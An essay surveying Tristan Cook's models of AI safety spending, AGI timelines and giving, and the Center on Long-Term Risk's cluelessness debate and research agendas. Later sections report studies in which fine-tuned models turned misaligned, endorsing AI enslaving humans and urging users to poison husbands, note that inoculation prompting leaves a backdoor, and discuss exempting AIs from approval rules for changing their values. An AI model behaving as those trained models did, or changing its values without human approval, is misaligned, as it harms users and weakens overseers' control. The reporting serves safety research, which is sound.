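One mistake is in how Cook modelled the fire alarm. Cook expected money to achieve less in the rush after an alarm, so lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. But the effect of a lower exponent depends on the unit of money. If spending is $400 million a year and is measured in millions, 400^0.3 is about 6.0 and 400^0.05 is about 1.3, so returns fall after the alarm, as Cook intended. If the same spending is measured in billions, 0.4^0.3 is about 0.76 and 0.4^0.05 is about 0.96, so returns rise.

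Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that the code works in units of a million, so the reversal shouldn't arise. Cook proposed keeping the same exponent throughout and multiplying the returns after the alarm by a constant. The November simulation used the same returns before and after an alarm, so it should avoid this error.

The same problem affects the paper's separate results on fire alarms. Cook and Corlouer had found, oddly, that the prospect of an alarm raises the best rate of spending before it. In the exchange with Trammell, Cook took the more natural view that good opportunities after an alarm are a reason to save, so the spending rates in the main results would be too high if many such opportunities exist. In a later, undated comment, Cook called the implementation "subtly problematic" and said that no corrected results had been computed. Cook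 had hoped to write a follow-up with Trammell's corrections, lower total funding and shorter timelines, but none appears among the posts on Cook's forum profile.

Trammell also objected to the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other donors and AI developers will respond. This makes the problem a game, and games become intractable much faster as one adds detail. Cook accepted the point. The project had begun with funding for s-risks from AI, which had more or less one large funder, and the assumption fits existential risk less well. Cook still thought it was good enough, because the funders share a goal and AI companies were probably not putting more effort into capabilities in response to safety work. The first reason is weaker than it seems, since funders with the same goal can still disagree about timelines, which gives each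 a reason to adjust to what the others do.

### Timelines and the value of money after AGI

In March 2023 Cook returned to patient philanthropy and tried to define it. All large funders hold some money back, so saving alone doesn't make a donor patient. Cook preferred to call people patient if they think the community is spending too fast. That view could be reasonable for someone who sees few good opportunities now, expects excellent ones just before AGI, or thinks money will still be useful afterwards. Cook's own "main crux" was AI timelines. If the chance of AGI this century were below 50%, Cook would almost certainly want the community to spend less now.

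Cook also suggested that patient and impatient donors could trade. The patient donor would fund the impatient donor's favourite projects for some years, and the impatient donor would later repay them by giving or investing as the patient donor wishes.

Cook commented publicly on the value of money after AGI on 3 February 2025, a few days after the announcement that Cook would lead CLR. A biologist had asked on the EA Forum whether short timelines were a reason to give more to global health now (ScienceMon, 2025, *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*). Caleb Maresca answered that AI might replace most human labour, which would make capital more valuable and leave billions of people in need of help. Cook disagreed, guessing that capital most likely won't be useful and that "more aggressive donating makes sense".

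Asked why, Cook explained on 5 February that the most likely single outcome of AGI was human disempowerment or extinction. With less confidence, Cook added that most good outcomes would be so strange that it was unclear what private wealth would mean. This supports leaving leftover money out of the spending model, but not conclusively. Although savings are worthless if everyone is dead, a modest chance that they could do a great deal of good in other outcomes would still give them some value. Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, agreed that money would eventually stop mattering but expected a transition period in which donors would know more and could still influence events.

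Forecasts in 2026 still span the whole range of the paper's scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI that outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical work by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, moved his median forecast for a narrower milestone, AI that makes human programmers dispensable to an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Funding has grown. Cook and Corlouer's figures for the two biggest funders came to about $110 million a year, whereas *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), from the non-profit funding platform Manifund, put safety spending in the hundreds of millions. One grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended about $34 million in grants in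 2025, including about $29 million (86%) for AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). But the paper's advice concerns the share of capital spent, and these totals don't show how much capital funders have. Capital may be growing faster than spending, since Manifund expected billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety work. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that this coming money is a reason to give early, because it will arrive slowly and small donors can start neglected projects before it does.

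### Three shorter posts on giving

Cook applied the same reasoning to donors outside AI safety in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (July 2022). Some interventions, such as pain relief, do all their good at once, while others, such as education, pay off over many years. If AGI will either kill everyone or end poverty, the later benefits of slow interventions may never matter, so short timelines favour fast ones. Cook only weakly endorsed the practical advice, which included preparing to spend quickly if a warning of AGI came. Wagner thought it close to parody for a funder who expects AGI to rush money into short-term welfare instead of trying to influence AGI. In 2025 Cook agreed that dumping money at the last minute was "a bit silly", but still defended a higher rate of spending. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*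 (Conrad, 2026) makes a similar case to animal welfare funders.

In the second post, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated the value of accurate timelines by comparing a funder's best schedule under a median AGI date of 2027 with the best one under a median of 2039. A funder who went from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed schedule accordingly, would gain about 40% in U (35% in the body of the post). A switch in the other direction would gain about 20%. Changes in confidence of less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, which suggests that funders needn't wait for precise forecasts.

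In January 2023 Cook turned to small donors. If someone gives a dollar to a charity that a large funder would otherwise have supported in full, the large funder keeps a dollar. If AGI arrives before the funder spends that dollar, the gift has achieved nothing. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money* assumes that the funder spends a fixed fraction f of its original capital each year, so after t years it has spent min(f·t, 1) of that capital. Averaging this fraction over possible AGI dates gives the share of the gift's apparent value that is real. For gifts to the global health charities that Open Philanthropy supported, Cook estimated this share at about 55% with a median AGI date of 2039 and about 35% with a median of 2030.

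Cook concluded that small donors might do better by giving to charities slightly too weak for the large funder to support, but expected the true effect to be smaller than the model's estimate. A commenter pointed out that the large funder might have years to react between AGI and the end of normal economic life. Cook, who had been "pretty sold on fast-takeoff", added that possibility to the model and found that it raised the result by only about five percentage points.

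A month later Cook advised most small donors not to think much about such effects. Cook's first recommendation was a donor lottery, in which people pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes. Only the winner then has to do the research and decide whether to spend now or wait.

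## Leading the Center on Long-Term Risk and the challenge of cluelessness

Jesse Clifton's doubts about the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) led to Cook's appointment. Clifton had thought for six years that reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world, but wrote in the handover announcement that we are "clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce them. This means we have no basis for saying whether the total long-run effects of such efforts are good or bad in expectation. Clifton found it plausible that we are also clueless about attempts to improve total welfare.

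CLR's three other conceptual researchers, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view. But the board and the rest of the staff still supported CLR's existing priorities, so Clifton thought it made no sense to lead CLR. Clifton began working part-time at the funder Polaris Ventures, running its animal welfare grants. Mia Taylor, the new interim Research Director, planned to spend four months exploring other options before deciding whether to stay.

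### The argument for cluelessness

After the handover, DiGiovanni published a long version of the argument as a sequence of posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. The sequence lists *Winning isn't enough*, an essay with Clifton as first author, as background reading. A later summary, *Cluelessness*, splits the argument into three premises.

An impartial altruist gives weight to everyone an action affects, however distant in space or time. According to the normative premise, they can prefer action A to action B on those grounds only if they expect A's total consequences to be better than B's, based on beliefs that fit the evidence.

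The epistemic premise is about what those beliefs look like. Normally one lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and works out an expected value. But many of the outcomes that matter most in the far future haven't occurred to anyone in much detail, which DiGiovanni calls unawareness. When the evidence is too thin to pick out one number, reasonable beliefs are a range, or more exactly a set P of probability functions. A is then better than B only if

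E_p[V(A)] > E_p[V(B)] for every p in P,

where V is the total value of the consequences. If some members of the set favour A and others favour B, neither action is better. This is different from a tie, because a small bonus added to A would break a tie but usually wouldn't settle a comparison like this one.

The empirical premise is that all real attempts to help the far future are in this position. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we can't say which of two strategies has the higher expected value once we allow for what we are unaware of. Very little constrains how we should model possibilities we haven't thought of.

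Suppose, in a hypothetical case close to CLR's work, that a charity persuades a developer to train its AI to demand less when it bargains with other AIs. Fewer disputes then end in a catastrophic war, but the AI is also easier to exploit, so a cruel rival may gain more power. To use invented numbers, suppose the evidence is consistent with the risk of war falling by 1 to 3 percentage points and the risk of a cruel takeover rising by 0.5 to 4 points, and both outcomes would involve equal suffering. The net effect could be anything from a 2.5-point fall in risk to a 3-point rise. The midpoints give a rise of 0.25 points, but slightly different ranges would give a fall. The calculation also leaves out any effects that nobody has thought of.

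Critics have disputed each part of this. Some hold that a rational person always has a single probability for everything, however thin the evidence. Someone whose probability for an event is "between 10% and 80%" might turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit, which looks irrational. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* suggests keeping the ranges but using a less demanding rule for acting on them, so that an option doesn't have to be better under every probability function in the set. A simpler reply is that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall doesn't make them exactly symmetric, and that learning of one new effect would usually break the symmetry anyway.

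The empirical premise seems the easiest to test, since if it is true, well-meaning projects should often do the opposite of what people expected. Asked for a clear case, DiGiovanni offered campaigns to get people to eat less beef. These seem good for animals, but people may eat chicken instead, and the same amount of meat takes many more chickens than cows. The questioner replied that advocates had known about this problem since at least 2007, so they had misjudged a familiar risk rather than overlooked it. DiGiovanni thought such cases still count, because people who know of a danger only in outline tend to give it too little weight. The example shows that a neglected side effect can reverse a verdict, but not that this happens often enough to make every long-term project indeterminate. A movement only about fifteen years old can't supply much evidence on that either way.

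Clifton's move to animal welfare is consistent with one partial response to cluelessness. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises, Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé develop the idea of setting aside the beneficiaries about whom one is clueless and choosing what is best for the rest. A donor would then ignore the unknowable effects on people in a million years and consider the hens that a campaign would free from cages. The paper concludes that this favours helping those alive now or soon over longtermism. One drawback is that the method can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Clifton was also not confident that animal welfare work escapes cluelessness.

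### Cook and Taylor's position

In the same announcement, Cook and Taylor agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that they were probably unaware of many important considerations. They added that s-risks pose a difficulty of their own because the outcomes CLR wants to prevent are unlikely in absolute terms. A project that halves a one-in-a-thousand risk lowers it by 0.05 percentage points. A side effect that makes some equally bad outcome 0.06 points more likely would outweigh that, and nobody can measure effects so small. Even so, they remained "convinced that CLR's mission of s-risk reduction should continue".

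This accepts the risk of doing harm without rebutting the argument. Cook and Taylor grant most of what DiGiovanni says about unawareness and don't say which premise they reject. They may think a careful best guess is good enough to act on, which would amount to rejecting the epistemic premise, but they don't argue for that view in the announcement.

However, the argument doesn't imply that they should stop. If no option is better than any other in expectation, closing CLR is no better than running it, so it is permissible to continue. To conclude that they should continue, they need some reason to think that work on s-risks does more good than harm, and the strategy they published in February 2025 made finding one a research project.

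### The 2025 strategy and its results

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* (2025), Taylor and Cook planned to put most of CLR's research effort into experiments on large language models. They reasoned that many promising technical measures against s-risks would have to go through AI laboratories, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community, so CLR needed skills and contacts those groups would value. They wanted CLR to be known by the end of the year as a leader in one research area relevant to s-risks. The three candidates were how models acquire personas, how models behave in long interactions with one another, and how to get AI assistants to help with strategy research.

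They also set up an agenda called "strategic readiness" to study when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risk. They planned to use scenario planning and models of interventions' effects to identify the conditions in which CLR should act.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) allows a comparison with these aims.

| Aim for 2025 | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
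| Choose one research area and build a reputation in it | Chose model personas; OpenAI and Anthropic published follow-up work |
| Work out when interventions are robust | Developed frameworks, mostly unpublished, and released one memo |
| Hire three researchers | Named one hire, Daniel Tan, from the summer fellowship |
| Run the summer fellowship | Ran it with four fellows, after record applications |
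| Run the introductory Foundations Course again | Finished the first run |

CLR's research went better than its community building. It attributed the shortfall to staff departures in 2024 and 2025, including Taylor's in August. Niels Warncke then took over the empirical research.

CLR's best-known result came from a collaboration with Jan Betley of Truthful AI, another research group. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples presented the insecure code as material for a computer security class. In a version published in *Nature* in 2026, some models gave misaligned answers as much as 50% of the time.

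Taylor and colleagues found something similar after training models to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry to a flawed marking scheme. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then encouraged users to poison their husbands.

CLR researchers also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues added an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then left it out when they later used the model. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already prompts the model to answer in Spanish, so training changes its general habits less.

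Cook is not listed as an author on any of these papers. Cook contributed by setting the direction with Taylor and running the organisation.

### The two research agendas in late 2026

CLR asked donors for $400,000 for 2026. It planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one researcher for strategic readiness and a community coordinator. Tan left on sabbatical in May, and one empirical researcher, Vili Kohonen, joined in June, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). By November CLR also had a research community manager, Santeri Tani. DiGiovanni was Research Lead, in charge of the conceptual work, and Taylor and Clifton sat on the board of trustees. The summer fellowship took ten people in 2024, four in 2025 and eight in 2026. Six of the 2026 fellows worked on personas.

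The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) uses "persona" to mean a bundle of traits that tend to occur together. A language model learns many such bundles from human writing, so training it to show one trait can bring out others in the same bundle. This would explain why a model that learns to slip bad code past users also starts giving malicious advice. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which Warncke wrote, focuses most on sadism, spite and other traits that would motivate an AI to cause harm. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill everyone, but one that wants them to suffer could produce something far worse than an empty universe. In mid-2026 the team decided to narrow its work to malevolent personas.

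CLR can't study the systems it is worried about, because they don't exist yet, and no single path to catastrophe looks especially likely. So Warncke's team picked a subject that should be useful to understand in many scenarios. That is a sensible hedge, but it doesn't establish that the work helps on balance. Knowing how to keep spite out of a model may also help someone put it in. Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reported a smaller side effect of inoculation prompting in 2026. It leaves a backdoor, because prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait.

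The other agenda deals with bargaining between AIs. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. If p is the list of strategies the agents would have used, f(p) the changed list and u_i the payoff to agent i, the requirement is

u_i(f(p)) ≥ u_i(p) for every agent i and every p under consideration.

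In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) gives an example in which A and B negotiate over what values to build into a successor AI. A insists on a 50% share. B insists on 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

Now suppose each side adds a clause to its strategy saying that, if the talks fail and the other side has a similar clause, it will try to take over by force but without using doomsday devices. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so neither has given anything away. They still fight, but less destructively, and both prefer this to the original outcome. If only one side has the clause, it bargains exactly as before.

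The surrogate goal is an older version of the idea. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent gives its successor an extra goal that nobody had cared about before, so that anyone making threats will target that goal instead of what the agent originally valued.

This is the closest that CLR's current work comes to answering the cluelessness argument. In the earlier example, the charity reduced the risk of war by lowering one AI's demands, which made that AI exploitable. Raising its demands would have made war more likely. A safe Pareto improvement does neither, and it doesn't need the two sides to agree on what a fair split is. DiGiovanni therefore calls the approach "unusually robust".

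It can still backfire. An AI that expects a failed negotiation to be less damaging may demand 60% where it would otherwise have demanded 50%. If the other side turns out not to have the clause, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. According to DiGiovanni, this wouldn't happen if an agent demanded only what it would have demanded had it known that the other side wouldn't take part. Whether AIs need to meet that condition is an open question in the agenda.

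Well-meant safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never get permission. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the AI can't reach any human. This exception could have side effects of its own, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that efforts to keep these options open may do large unintended harm. The agenda therefore starts with narrow tests of whether current models make obvious mistakes, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer ones.

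All this deals with known ways of backfiring. The unawareness argument is mostly about unknown ones, and a design can't be checked against those. For someone who thinks best guesses are good enough, DiGiovanni's agenda improves on simply making AIs more conciliatory, but someone who accepts all three premises would still have no grounds for saying that it reduces suffering overall. The agenda is also a small effort so far. CLR said in its summer update that "very limited capacity" was holding the work back, and in August it ran a four-week online course partly to find people to hire.

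### Cook on a moratorium and on warning shots

Cook has also commented briefly on AI policy on the EA Forum. In a comment from before the change of leadership, Cook strongly agreed that a global moratorium on AI development would be great, but was unsure whether campaigners should aim for one or try to make AI developers race less. Cook compared this to the choice between demanding the abolition of factory farming and pushing for gradual improvements in welfare standards, and didn't say which was better in either case.

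A later comment is about whether smaller disasters would give warning before an attack that killed everyone. For many kinds of attack, the number of deaths roughly follows a power law, in which attacks become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. If that factor is ten, only about one in eight million attacks that kill at least a thousand people would kill all eight billion, so there would almost certainly be a great many warnings first.

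Cook accepted this reasoning for attacks of that kind but pointed out that others may be all-or-nothing. An engineered pathogen, for example, might either die out or spread across the whole world. If there were one successful all-or-nothing attack for every million ordinary attacks in the example, it would contribute eight times as much extinction risk as the million combined. Ordinary attacks would then provide nearly all the warnings but only a small share of the extinction risk. Cook was uncertain whether any all-or-nothing method exists, but argued that even a low probability of one existing and being used would account for most of the risk.

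The point is about forecasting, and it leaves open whether a smaller disaster would make people safer. Governments that tightened controls on dangerous pathogens after an ordinary attack might also prevent an all-or-nothing one. A pathogen that failed could also serve as a warning, if anyone found out what it was meant to do.
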